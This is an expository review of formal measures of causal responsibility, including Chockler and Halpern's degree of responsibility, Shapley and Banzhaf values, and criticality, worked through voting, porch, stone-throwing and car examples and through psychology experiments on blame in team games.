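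For each group of cars, Mu and Najib keep that group's actual behaviour and suppose that all the others do their best to prevent a crash. The probability of a crash is then:

- 1 if both cars behave as they did;
- 0.6 if car 1 does and car 2 brakes;
- 0.2 if car 2 does and car 1 brakes;
- 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both brake.

Car 1's failure to brake adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 to the risk if car 2 brakes and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.64. Car 2's failure adds 0.08 if car 1 brakes and 0.4 if it doesn't, for an average of 0.24. The two degrees of responsibility add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the cars could have avoided. The remaining 0.12 is due to the snow, and neither car is responsible for it.

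If the driver of car 1 was sure that car 2 wouldn't brake, the driver's blameworthiness would be 0.8 under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, ignoring costs. The Shapley value averages this figure with the one for the case in which car 2 brakes, so it doesn't depend on what the driver expected. For the same reason, it never assigns zero responsibility to every member of the squad. With ten live rounds, the first man to fire raises the probability of death from 0 to 1. Each man comes first in a tenth of the possible orders, so each gets 1/10, however sure he was that the others would fire.

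Car 1 gets most of the responsibility because it had the better chance of stopping. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that methods like this put more blame on agents who contribute more to a task, which may not fit people's intuitions about working together. The objection is fair if the concern is that a team's best member gets most of the blame whenever the team fails. It is less convincing at the junction, because the car that could easily have stopped did nothing.

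### One vote in a hundred

Chockler and Halpern had the Shapley value in mind from the beginning. At the end of their 2004 paper, they admit that the only voter in a 1–0 win and each of the hundred winners in a 100–99 win all have degree of responsibility 1, although the hundred may feel that their responsibility is more diffuse, as when people say "I wasn't the only one who voted for him!" Halpern was then working with the economist Itzhak Gilboa on a Shapley-based definition that would distinguish the two cases.

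We can do this by treating the winning voters as the players and asking which groups of them could have reversed the result by switching. The winners switch one at a time in random order, and each winner's share is the fraction of orders in which their switch reverses the result. At 6–5, the first switch reverses it, and each winner is first in 1/6 of the orders. At 11–0, the sixth switch reverses it, and each winner is sixth in 1/11 of the orders. Because the winners are interchangeable, each one's share is always 1 divided by the number of winners.

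| Result | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share | Sum of degrees | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100–99 | 1 | 1/100 | 100 | 1 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 | 6 | 1 |
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 | about 1.83 | 1 |

If a court charged each voter on the winning side a Shapley share of the damage, it would collect exactly the cost of the damage. If it charged them by degree of responsibility instead, it would collect a hundred times that cost after a 100–99 vote. Shapley shares also capture the feeling of being one of many.

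The drawback is that these shares no longer depend on the margin. Each voter on the winning side gets 1/100 at 100–99, when one switch would have changed the result, and also at 100–0, when nobody came close to changing it. Ada's share of a 2–0 vote is 1/2 whether the committee needed one yes vote or both. Chockler and Halpern designed their measure to tell these cases apart. At the missile base, the President and the two officers would likewise get 1/3 each, although any of them could have stopped the launch and could reasonably be told that it was entirely up to them.

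Forcing the shares to sum to one removes the margin, so one might drop that condition but still consider every group. The Banzhaf index, another measure of voting power from game theory, does this and gives every group the same weight. A winning voter's index is the probability that their vote would be decisive if each of the other winners tossed a coin to decide whether to switch sides. At 6–5, all five others would have to stay, which has probability 1/32. At 11–0, exactly five of the ten others would have to switch, which has probability 252/1,024, or about 0.25. The index therefore makes each winning voter about eight times as responsible in the landslide as in the close election, and the eleven values in the landslide add up to 2.7. It may be a sensible measure of power before a vote, but a measure of responsibility after one should assign each winning voter more in the close election.

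### Nine hundred pounds and a hundred

Dividing responsibility equally suits voters because their votes count equally. In another example from the end of their paper, Chockler and Halpern consider a porch that can bear only 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. They say each person has degree of responsibility 1/2, but that the one who dumped 900 pounds intuitively bears more responsibility.

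The 1/2 is wrong. Without the 100 pounds, the porch would have held the remaining 900, and it would easily have held without the 900. Both people are therefore pivotal and have degree 1. The mistake appears in both the preprint and the journal version.

The solution they propose is to give each variable a weight. If wt(X) is the weight of the action and wt(W) is the total weight of the other variables that must change, chosen to be as light as possible, the degree becomes

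wt(X)/(wt(W) + wt(X)).

When all weights equal 1, this formula reduces to the original 1/(k + 1). But the weights don't change the result for a porch that can bear 999 pounds. Each person's action is already pivotal without any other change, so the formula gives 900/900 for one person and 100/100 for the other, and both are 1.

The example works if the porch can bear only 99 pounds. Either load would then have been enough to bring it down, so each person becomes pivotal only if the other stays away, and the unweighted degrees really are 1/2. The weighted degrees are 900/(100 + 900) = 0.9 and 100/(900 + 100) = 0.1, as intuition suggests. The result for any other capacity depends on which loads were sufficient or necessary:

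| Porch can bear | Unweighted (900 lb, 100 lb) | Weighted | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 lb | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 100 to 899 lb | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 900 to 999 lb | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

(The middle row assumes that each person could only have dumped the whole load or nothing. As with the two polluters, an option to dump part of the 900 pounds could make the smaller load a cause.)

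The intuition that 900 pounds is worse than 100 is just as strong in the bottom row as in the top one, but no measure in the table captures it there. Weights affect the degree of responsibility only through the changes that other people would have to make, and when both loads are necessary, no such changes are needed. Getting 0.9 and 0.1 in every row would require dividing responsibility directly by weight, which would give a tenth of it to someone whose 100 pounds made no difference because the 900 pounds alone would have brought down the porch.

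Choosing the weights sometimes requires already knowing the degree of responsibility they should produce. Chockler and Halpern consider an 11–0 election in which one variable stands for voter 1 and another for the remaining ten voters. Changing that second variable is enough to make voter 1 pivotal, so voter 1's degree rises from 1/6 to 1/2. They say that suitable weights would fix this. The natural weight for ten voters is 10, but that gives 1/11. Getting back to 1/6 requires a weight of 5, because only five of the ten votes need to change.

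### Who pays for the bottle

Tort law often doesn't reduce responsibility in this way. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw stones that hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same time, and either stone alone would have broken it. Each thrower has degree of responsibility 1/2, which suggests that each owes $50. But Chockler and Halpern cite a standard legal principle that a defendant's responsibility doesn't shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Under *joint and several liability*, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy, which matters if Billy has no money.

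Friedenberg and Halpern think it more reasonable to take this rule as a sign that the law considers other things besides blame when it decides who pays than as a rejection of fractions altogether. Ned can claim the whole loss from Suzy. After paying him, she can try to recover a share from Billy, and at that point a court does need to divide the loss between them. A Shapley share is suited to Suzy's claim. The legal economists Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez argued in 2016 that it gives reasonable results, in line with some earlier court decisions, when the damage from each wrongdoer's act depends on what earlier wrongdoers did.

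Degrees of responsibility only partly match what Ned can claim. If it took both stones to break the bottle, each thrower has degree 1, which matches full liability. If one stone was enough, each has degree 1/2, but the law would still let Ned recover everything from either of them. This is sensible from Ned's point of view, since it would be strange if he could claim less from Suzy because someone else had also thrown a stone at his bottle.

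Courts may also assign responsibility to people whom the causal measures leave out. If Suzy's stone hits first, Billy's degree of responsibility is 0, but Chockler and Halpern expect a court would probably still hold him partly responsible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure could explain why, because it doesn't require his stone to have hit anything. If Billy thought there was a 30% chance that Suzy would miss, and knew that he wouldn't, his throw raised the probability of a broken bottle from 0.7 to 1. His blameworthiness is then 0.3, less any discount for the cost of not throwing.

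## Triangle counters and four chefs: the first tests on teams

Chockler and Halpern defended their measure with examples and intuitions, but collected no ratings from people. The first experimental test was *Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010), in which two psychologists at University College London asked people to share out responsibility after a team had won or lost a game. Team games suit the measure well because teams often lose with more failures than a loss requires, and because the players know the rule for winning, so the causal model is not in dispute.

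### Counting triangles

Each of the 69 participants played ten rounds in a team with three computer players. In each round, a diagram of triangles appeared for 12 seconds, and everyone had to count them, including the large triangles made up of smaller ones. Participants then saw the right answer, whether the team had won, and how far off each player had been. Finally, they used sliders from 0 to 10 to rate how responsible each of the four players, including themselves, was for the result.

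Gerstenberg and Lagnado randomly gave each participant one of three rules for turning the four errors into a result:

- *Total*: the team loses if the errors add up to more than 6.
- *Weakest player*: the team loses if its least accurate player is off by more than 2.
- *Best player*: the team wins only if at least one player is exactly right.

They compared the ratings with three predictions. The first matches responsibility to performance, so a player who is off by 4 gets 4 after a loss and 10 − 4 = 6 after a win. The second, the but-for test, gives a player 10 if a different answer from that player alone would have changed the result, and 0 otherwise. The third is the degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1), multiplied by 10 to fit the scale.

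Here is their example of a round lost under the weakest-player rule:

| Player | Error | Degree of responsibility × 10 | But-for test | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Toby | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Mark | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Kathy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

John and Toby were both off by more than 2, and either error was enough to lose the round. Neither was pivotal, so nobody is responsible under the but-for test. If John had been off by only 2, the result would have depended on Toby, so k = 1 and Toby gets 10 × 1/2 = 5. By the same reasoning, John also gets 5. Kathy and Mark were accurate enough, so they get 0. Matching still gives them some of the blame because it doesn't take the threshold into account.

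These four answers would also have lost under the other two rules, but with different degrees of responsibility. Under the total rule, the errors add up to 10, which is 4 too many. John could have saved the round alone by counting correctly, so he gets a rating of 10. Each of the others would have been pivotal if one other player had done better, so they get 5 each. Under the best-player rule, any of the four could have won the round with a correct answer, so they all get 10. Matching predicts the same ratings for this round under all three rules.

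People's ratings did depend on the rule. Gerstenberg and Lagnado correlated each measure's predictions with each participant's 40 ratings. The median correlation was 0.61 for the degree of responsibility, 0.46 for the but-for test and 0.42 for matching. The degree of responsibility fitted 52 of the 69 participants best, and matching fitted the other 17. The but-for test fitted nobody best. This is unsurprising, because it differs from the degree of responsibility only in giving 0 to players who were causes of the result without being pivotal.

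This is a good result for a formula that has no adjustable parameters and was not designed to predict ratings. Still, a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only about 37% of the variation in a participant's ratings, and some of the remaining variation followed a pattern. After a loss, participants gave more blame to players with larger errors under all three rules. Under the weakest-player rule, they blamed an error of 4 more than an error of 3, although both were over the limit and the formula gives them the same value. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suggest that weighting the measure by the size of the error might improve the fit.

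### One big change or several small ones

The size of an error also affects how far away an alternative seems. But the formula counts John's improvement from 4 to 2 as one change, and would do the same for an improvement from 40 to 2.

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, point out that one could count points of error instead of players. Suppose player A is off by 3 under the weakest-player rule, and the only other player over the limit is B. If B is also off by 3, B would have to improve by one point to make A pivotal. If B is off by 5, B would have to improve by three. A's degree of responsibility is 1/2 in both cases if we count players, but it falls from 1/2 to 1/4 if we count points. As with the voter who controlled a block of eight votes, the result depends on the unit of change, and the facts of the game don't settle which unit to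 use.

*The allocation of responsibility amongst multiple causes* (Gerstenberg, 2009) reports a second triangle-game experiment, which replicated the first and added a task. Participants had to reverse each round's result, for example from a loss to a win, by changing the players' answers as little as possible. They treated several small changes as a smaller departure from what had happened than one big change, which is some evidence that people don't measure such a departure by counting players.

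In the example round under the total rule, the team could win if John's answer were perfect or if every player's answer were one point better. Either would reduce the total error from 10 to 6. The formula counts the first as one change and the second as four, so it ranks them in the opposite order from most participants. This mismatch matters because the formula uses only the number of changes. It may matter less in games where each player either succeeds or fails, which the researchers used in their later experiments.

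### Sweets for a good throw

The result also depends on what researchers ask people to hand out. *What's fair?* (Koskuba, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2018) used the same three kinds of rule in a simpler game. Two cartoon characters each threw a ball at a target with three rings. Depending on the rule, the team won if the two throws together scored enough points, if both balls landed inside the outer ring, or if at least one hit the centre. In the second of two experiments, 90 children and 45 adults added sweets to each character's bag or took sweets away.

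Even the four- and five-year-olds treated the same pair of throws differently under different rules. But the degree of responsibility was the best fit for only 3 of the 135 participants, all adults. The most common pattern, in about 39% of participants, was a compromise between how well the character had thrown and whether the team had won.

The count of three slightly understates how well the measure did. Under the points rule, the measure makes the same predictions as a model that rewards winners and penalises losers, and Koskuba and colleagues assigned the 18 people whom both models fitted equally well to the simpler model. That leaves 88 participants for whom the measure made distinctive predictions. It predicts, for example, that a character who hits the centre should get less when the partner hits it too and one hit was enough. Only 13 of the 88 showed any such reduction in reward or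 penalty, and only one of them was an adult.

One explanation is that people don't base rewards on responsibility for the result. When both characters had to throw well and only one did, the team lost, yet 75% of participants gave extra sweets to the one who had hit the centre. They can hardly have thought that this character was responsible for the loss. Another possibility is that the triangle game compared the measure only with weak alternatives. Gerstenberg and Lagnado did not test a model that combined a player's accuracy with the team's result in this way, and such a model might have fit some of the 52 better.

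### Equal shares and hard diagrams

The triangle game also had a more basic problem. Lagnado and colleagues went back to the ratings from overdetermined rounds and sorted them by k, the number of other players who would have had to change to make a player pivotal. Ratings fell as k rose from 0 to 2, as the measure predicts. But two explanations that don't involve pivotality predict the same pattern.

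*Diffusion of responsibility* is the idea that each person is less responsible when more people share the responsibility. In its simplest form, everyone who failed gets an equal share of a fixed amount of blame. If f players are over the limit under the weakest-player rule, each gets a share of 1/f. The degree of responsibility is also 1/f, because for a given player to be pivotal, the other f − 1 would have to improve, so k = f − 1 and 1/(k + 1) = 1/f. The two accounts also agree on the credit for a win under the best-player rule, where each of the c players who counted correctly gets 1/c.

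Degree of responsibility does differ from diffusion, which divides responsibility equally, in rounds that were not overdetermined. If all four players are accurate under the weakest-player rule, each is necessary for the win and has degree 1, whereas equal shares would be 1/4. The triangle game included such rounds, but Gerstenberg and Lagnado did not test diffusion as a separate model.

The other explanation is the difficulty of the task. All four players counted the same triangles, so if three of them were badly wrong, the diagram was probably hard, and people blame someone less for failing at something hard. If only one player was wrong, the diagram was probably easy, and the failure looks worse. This explanation also predicts that blame falls as the number of failures rises, but the prediction doesn't depend on the rule for winning.

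The triangle game couldn't separate these explanations because every player's failure had the same effect on the team. Separating them required a team whose members had different roles.

### Four chefs

Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012), in *Finding fault*, invented a television cooking contest for this purpose. Four chefs prepare a meal of two starters, a main dish and a dessert. The team wins if at least one starter is good, the main dish is good and the dessert is good. Call the chefs who make the starters A and B, the one who makes the main dish C and the one who makes the dessert D. With 1 for success and 0 for failure, the team's result is

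T = min(max(A, B), C, D).

The two starter chefs are *substitutes*, because the team needs only one of them to succeed. A starter chef and the main-dish chef are *complements*, because the team needs both a good starter and a good main dish. The chefs drew lots for the dishes, so nobody was to blame for taking on the wrong one.

Suppose the team loses and A's starter was bad. The measure predicts that the success of another chef will affect A's blame in opposite directions, depending on which chef it was:

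- If all four dishes were bad, A would have been pivotal if C and D had both succeeded. So k = 2 and A's degree of responsibility is 1/3.
- If only B's starter was good, A would have been pivotal if C and D had succeeded and B had failed. So k = 3 and the degree falls to 1/4.
- If only C's main dish was good, A would have been pivotal if D had succeeded. So k = 1 and the degree rises to 1/2.

If blame were split equally among those who failed, each share would be 1/4 in the first case and 1/3 in both of the others, whoever succeeded. Task difficulty also gives no reason for A's blame to fall when B succeeds, because B's good starter shows that making one was possible.

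The participants, 83 education students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, rated each chef's blame on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, 61 psychology students at University College London judged a team with the same structure playing a different game. Each player clicked on a dot that moved after every click, and succeeded by reaching a minimum number of clicks in a fixed time. The students first tried the game themselves, then rated each player's blame from 0 to 10. This experiment added a case in which C and D both succeed, which makes A pivotal.

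| Who succeeded | A's equal share of blame | k | A's degree of responsibility | Mean blame for A, cooking | Mean blame for A, dot clicking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/4 | 2 | 1/3 | 5.55 | 5.75 |
| B, A's substitute | 1/3 | 3 | 1/4 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| C, A's complement | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 5.43 | 6.00 |
| C and D, both complements | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | – | 6.95 |

In both experiments, A got less blame when B succeeded than when C succeeded or nobody did. Equal shares can't explain this, since three people failed whether B or C succeeded. Task difficulty can't explain it either, especially in the second experiment, where all four players did the same task and B's success showed that it could be done. A pure but-for test also fails, because it gives A no blame in the first three rows.

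### What the measure got wrong

The clearest failure is in the third row. When C succeeded, A's blame should have risen from 1/3 to 1/2, but it hardly changed in either experiment, and neither difference was statistically significant. Diffusion also predicts a rise, so it can't explain the result any better. A's blame rose only when both complements succeeded.

The sizes of the changes don't fit the formula either. For k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the dot-clicking ratings were 6.95, 6.00, 5.75 and 3.69. The formula gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the largest drop should come first and the smallest last, but the last drop was by far the largest. Halpern calls 1/(k + 1) "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions the psychologist Denis Hilton's suggestion that responsibility might decrease exponentially, for example as 1/2ᵏ. That would give 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which also has its smallest drop at the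 end.

A simpler explanation for the large drop is that participants may have judged A less harshly because B had already made a good starter, and A's bad one therefore did the team no harm. The formula also lowers A's responsibility in this case, but only by adding one more change to the count.

Another result goes against the measure more directly. When all four failed, two changes would have made any one of them pivotal, so all four have degree 1/3. Yet participants in both experiments blamed C and D more than A and B. They also blamed D more than A when C had succeeded, by 6.09 to 5.43 for the chefs and 7.07 to 6.00 for the dot clickers, although both players needed only one change. (Participants in both experiments had judged the members' responsibility or importance before learning any results, which may have drawn extra attention to the players whom the team could not do without.)

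### Counting every route

Zultan and colleagues think that the minimum number of changes leaves out how many ways there are to make a person pivotal. When everyone fails, there is only one way to make A pivotal with two changes, which is for C and D to succeed. But there are two ways to make D pivotal with two changes, because C can succeed together with either A or B.

They illustrate the intuition with a salsa team. To compete, the team needs Alice and at least one of her three partners, Bob, Chuck and Dan, but nobody turns up. Each would have been pivotal after one change, so each has degree of responsibility 1/2. Yet most people would blame Alice more. Her absence would have been decisive if any one of the three men had come, while Bob's would have been decisive only if Alice had.

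Their revised measure uses all such routes. A *route* is a set of changes to other members that would make the person pivotal. A set does not count if a smaller set of the same changes would be enough. For instance, when D's team has failed completely, D would be pivotal if A, B and C all succeeded, but we leave that route out because D would also be pivotal if only A and C succeeded.

The next step is to combine the remaining routes into one number that can take the place of k. Zultan and colleagues wanted this number to have three properties. It should get smaller with every extra route, it should get larger if a route becomes longer, and it should equal k when there is only one route. If the routes need n₁, n₂ and so on up to n_m changes, their choice is

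N = 1/(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/n_m),

and the person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1). If the person is already pivotal, N = 0 and responsibility is 1. Engineers use the same formula for electrical resistors connected in parallel. Each route offers some resistance, long routes offer more, and adding another route always lowers the total.

For the cooking team with four failures, the results are:

- A has one route, with two changes. N = 1/(1/2) = 2, and A's responsibility is 1/(2 + 1) = 1/3, as before.
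- D has two routes, with two changes each. N = 1/(1/2 + 1/2) = 1, and D's responsibility is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

A and B have equal responsibility, as do C and D, which matches the order of the ratings. The measure also gets the order right when only C succeeds. A then has one route of one change, so A's responsibility is 1/2. D has two such routes, so N = 1/2 and D's responsibility is 2/3. Alice has three such routes and a responsibility of 3/4, while each of her partners still has 1/2.

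The argument doesn't require this particular formula, since many others have the same three properties. Zultan and colleagues also leave open whether people add up routes in their heads. The number may just reflect how easily people can imagine an alternative in which the person would have made the difference. Halpern discussed the finding in his 2014 paper and thought that a small change to the original definition could account for it.

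The revision seems to answer an objection that Baier and colleagues raised to using only the smallest set of changes, which is that it ignores how many other sets there are. But it overcorrects badly in large groups. Consider again the eleven-person election that Mr. B wins:

| Result | Routes to making a supporter pivotal | Original measure | Multiple-routes measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6–5 | already pivotal | 1 | 1 |
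| 7–4 | 6 routes of one change | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 8–3 | 21 routes of two | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 9–2 | 56 routes of three | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 10–1 | 126 routes of four | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| 11–0 | 252 routes of five | 0.17 | 0.98 |

At 11–0, N = 5/252 and responsibility is 252/257. After the first surplus vote, each supporter's responsibility goes up as the victory gets more lopsided, because the number of routes grows much faster than their length. Chockler and Halpern introduced degrees of responsibility to capture the opposite intuition, that responsibility should go down. Zultan and colleagues applied their formula only to teams of four, in which nobody has more than three routes, so the problem doesn't appear in their data. Using the formula for committees would require limiting the effect of extra routes.

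### A new team for the revised measure

Zultan and colleagues had devised the revision to explain ratings they already had, so they needed new ones to test it. In their third experiment, 40 people in the United States, recruited online, judged another team of four dot clickers. This team wins if D succeeds and, in addition, either C succeeds or A and B both do:

T = min(max(min(A, B), C), D).

(The formula printed in the paper describes the cooking team again, but the text, the diagram and the predictions all fit this rule.)

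A and B are now complements, and C is a substitute for the two of them together. If all four fail, A has only one route, which takes two changes (B and D succeed), so A's responsibility is 1/3. C also has only one route, which takes one change (D succeeds), so C's responsibility is 1/2. D has two routes, one that takes one change (C succeeds) and one that takes two (A and B succeed). So N = 1/(1/1 + 1/2) = 2/3, and D's responsibility is 1/(2/3 + 1) = 0.6. The original measure counts only D's shorter route and gives D 1/2, the same as C.

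Participants rated blame from 0 to 20. Zultan and colleagues report these means:

| Who succeeded | Player | Original measure | Multiple-routes measure | Mean blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 13.00 |
| | B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 13.35 |
| | C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 15.35 |
| | D | 1/2 | 0.6 | 19.25 |
| Only B | A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 12.08 |
| | C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 11.87 |
| | D | 1/2 | 2/3 | 19.08 |
| Only C | A | 1/4 | 1/4 | 8.13 |
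| | D | 1 | 1 | above 19 |

When everyone failed, people blamed D more than C, and C more than A and B, as the revised measure predicts. They also blamed D more than C when B succeeded. A's blame fell sharply when C succeeded, which again shows the effect of a substitute. It again did not rise when B, a complement, succeeded. Three experiments have now found this, so it looks like a real gap in both versions of the measure. One success brings A closer to being pivotal, but people seem to give A no extra blame while someone else's failure is still enough to lose the game.

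Zultan and colleagues were surprised that C's blame dropped from 15.35 to 11.87 when B succeeded. Both measures give C 1/2 in either case, because they depend on how close C was to being pivotal, and C needs only D to succeed whether or not B does. The researchers point out that B and C are substitutes in this team, so the drop fits the general principle that a substitute's success reduces blame, even though it doesn't follow from the formula. The drop also makes sense because C was the only player who could have completed that part of the task alone when nobody had succeeded, whereas either A or C could have completed it once B had. Participants gave A and C almost the same blame in that second case. Neither measure accounts for how close C was to being unnecessary.

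D's ratings are the main evidence that people count routes, but they have another possible explanation. They were above 19 out of 20 whoever else succeeded, whereas under the revised measure D's responsibility rises from 0.6 to 2/3 when B succeeds and to 1 when C does. Zultan and colleagues suggest that the scale left no room for a rise. But if people thought D was only about three-fifths responsible when all four failed, it is odd that they gave D nearly the maximum. They may simply have noticed that the team could not win without D. The same explanation fits the cooking team, where C and D had more routes than the starter chefs and were also the two members nobody could replace. In both teams, the players with extra routes were exactly the indispensable ones, so we can't tell from these experiments whether people were counting routes or blaming the players the team most depended on from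 the start.

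## Teams where all must succeed or one is enough: importance judged in advance

Suppose two players each attempt a task for their team, and both fail. If one success would have been enough for the team to win, each player was pivotal and has degree of responsibility 1. If the team needed both successes, it would have taken one change, the other player succeeding, to make either player pivotal, so each has degree 1/2. But people rate a player as more responsible for the loss when the team needed everyone to succeed (an *all-needed* team) than when one success would have been enough (a *one-needed* team).

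The multiple-routes measure can't explain this reversal, because it also gives 1 and 1/2 here. Lagnado and colleagues propose that people also consider a member's *criticality*, which is how much the group's chance of success depends on that member, judged before anyone has played. A player in the all-needed team knows that the team can't win without them, whereas a player in the one-needed team has a partner who might win the game anyway. They propose that people combine criticality with how close the member came to being pivotal, which can be judged only after the game.

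### How much a team depends on a member

Suppose several people watch an attack that any one of them could stop, and nobody does. Each bystander is pivotal and has degree of responsibility 1, whether there is one bystander or ten. Yet the psychologists Latané and Darley found in the 1960s that people feel less responsible when others could also have helped. But if there are three bystanders and stopping the attack would take all of them, none can use the presence of the other two as an excuse.

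Lagnado and colleagues capture both intuitions by comparing the team's chances with and without the member's success:

criticality = 1 − p(team succeeds if the member fails)/p(team succeeds if the member succeeds)

It is 0 for a member who makes no difference to the team's chances, and 1 for a member the team can't succeed without. For a player whose partner has an even chance of succeeding:

- In the all-needed team, the chance of winning is 0 if the player fails and 1/2 if the player succeeds. Criticality is 1 − 0/(1/2) = 1.
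- In the one-needed team, the chance is 1/2 if the player fails and 1 if the player succeeds. Criticality is 1 − (1/2)/1 = 1/2.

With four players, criticality is still 1 in the all-needed team but falls to 1/8 in the one-needed team. In the cooking contest, it is 1/2 for each starter chef and 1 for the main-dish and dessert chefs. That fits the finding that people blamed those two chefs more when all four dishes were bad, although all four chefs had the same degree of responsibility.

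Lagnado and colleagues tried two other ways to measure importance in advance. One is a sharing rule that gives 1 to every member the team can't do without and divides 1 equally among members who can replace each other. The other is the probability that the member will turn out to be pivotal, which economists had used to study contributions to public goods. This probability can't explain the reversal. In a two-person team, A is pivotal if B succeeds when both must succeed, and if B fails when one success is enough. If B is equally likely to succeed or fail, both probabilities are 1/2.

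The experiment used eight teams, which give A these values:

| To win, the team needs | Criticality of A, by the formula | By the sharing rule | Chance that A is pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any one of four players | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| All four players | 1 | 1 | 1/8 |
| C, D and either A or B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| A, B and either C or D | 1 | 1 | 3/8 |
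| D and any one of A, B and C | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| A and any one of B, C and D | 1 | 1 | 7/8 |

The 40 participants, recruited online, first rated how critical A was for each team's outcome. Their average ratings correlated 0.97 with the sharing rule and 0.62 with the chance of being pivotal. The formula's predictions are so close to the sharing rule's that Lagnado and colleagues used the simpler rule for the rest of their analysis.

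### Changing one factor at a time

The same participants then judged how responsible A was for the result in 36 rounds of the dot-clicking game. They saw the rounds in nine sets of four, and gave ratings from 0 to 100. Some sets kept A's criticality the same and varied how close A was to being pivotal, and others did the reverse. In these two sets, A always failed and the team always lost:

| To win, the team needs | Who succeeded | k | A's criticality (sharing rule) | Mean rating of A |
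|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Set 1:* A, B and either C or D | Nobody | 2 | 1 | 48.0 |
| | B | 1 | 1 | 57.6 |
| | Enough others to make A pivotal (two cases) | 0 | 1 | 82.1 and 90.0 |
| *Set 2:* C, D and either A or B | Nobody | 2 | 1/2 | 31.4 |
| A, B and either C or D | Nobody | 2 | 1 | 54.2 |
| D and any one of A, B and C | Nobody | 1 | 1/3 | 25.1 |
| A and any one of B, C and D | Nobody | 1 | 1 | 66.4 |

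Ratings rose as A got closer to being pivotal in the first set, and rose with criticality in the second, so neither factor is enough by itself. In the second set, the A who needed only one change to become pivotal got 25.1 in one team, less than the 31.4 for an A who needed two changes but was harder to replace. (One case appears in both sets, and its rating differs by six points, so it is safest to compare ratings within a set.)

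The reversal itself shows up among the two-person teams. Lagnado and Gerstenberg, in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, put the four possible combinations side by side:

| Team | What happened | A's degree of responsibility | A's criticality | Rank of A's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-needed | Both succeeded, team won | 1/2 | 1/2 | Lowest |
| One-needed | Both failed, team lost | 1 | 1/2 | Third |
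| All-needed | Both failed, team lost | 1/2 | 1 | Second |
| All-needed | Both succeeded, team won | 1 | 1 | Highest |

The reversal also appeared in the four-person teams. When everyone failed, A got a higher rating in the all-needed team, where it would have taken three changes to make A pivotal, than in the one-needed team, where A was already pivotal.

### How well the combination fits

To predict all 36 average ratings, Lagnado and colleagues combined the two factors in a weighted sum:

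responsibility = a + w × criticality + (1 − w) × closeness

Here closeness is the degree of responsibility 1/(k + 1), a is a constant, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Criticality alone correlated 0.67 with the ratings, and closeness alone 0.77. Combined, they correlated 0.90 with the ratings, which accounts for 81% of the variation in the average ratings.

This is strong evidence for criticality but weaker evidence for counting changes. If we replace the degree of responsibility with the but-for test, the correlation is still 0.89. The two measures made nearly the same predictions for these 36 rounds, so the experiment is a poor test of which is better. In the first set above, the main sign that people consider how close A is to being pivotal is the modest rise from 48.0 to 57.6 when B succeeds, which is smaller than the jump when A becomes pivotal.

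The combined model also has trouble with the reversal it was meant to explain. Ignoring the constant, it gives A a rating of 1 − w/2 when both players fail in the one-needed team, and 1/2 + w/2 when they fail in the all-needed team. The second is larger only if w is above 1/2. But the single weight that best fits all the ratings is slightly below 1/2, so the model puts these two cases in the wrong order by a small margin. To get the order right, Lagnado and colleagues let the weight vary between sets of rounds. People may well attend to different things when they compare different cases, but the model doesn't predict when.

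Some ratings differ even though criticality and pivotality are the same. Suppose a team needs A and any one of three others, and only A fails. A is critical and pivotal, and would stay pivotal unless all three others had failed too. A's mean rating was 95.1 here, but 84.1 when one other failure would have been enough to make A's irrelevant. Wins showed the same pattern. A's mean rating was 83.8 when it would have taken three changes to make A's success irrelevant, and 72.3 when it would have taken one. The original measure gives 1 in all four cases because it counts only the changes needed to make A pivotal, and A already is.

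Lagnado and colleagues suggest also counting the changes that would stop a player from being pivotal. This could explain why people in the triangle game gave more blame to players with larger errors even when every player was pivotal. But it would not explain the reversal, because any measure that always ranks a pivotal player above one who isn't pivotal will get those two cases wrong.

### Money and machines

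People may care about criticality because a player who knows the team can't win without them ought to try harder. Lagnado and Gerstenberg tested how far the pattern extends by showing new participants the same structures in three other forms. In the first, players chose whether to give money towards a bonus for everyone. In the second, they chose whether to take money, which could cost everyone the bonus. The third replaced the players with machine parts, and participants judged how far a part had caused the machine to pass or fail a test. Average ratings in the three versions correlated 0.92, 0.89 and 0.95 with those for the original game.

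The version with taking shows that criticality concerns the *good* outcome. If one player taking money is enough to cancel the bonus, keeping it requires everyone to hold back, so each player is fully critical. People held two takers more responsible in this case than when it took both of them to cancel the bonus. Spellman and Kincannon had found something similar in 2001 with a murder story, in which two gunmen got higher causal ratings when either shot would have killed the victim than when it took both. (A shot that can kill by itself may also sound like a better shot, a complication that the games avoid.)

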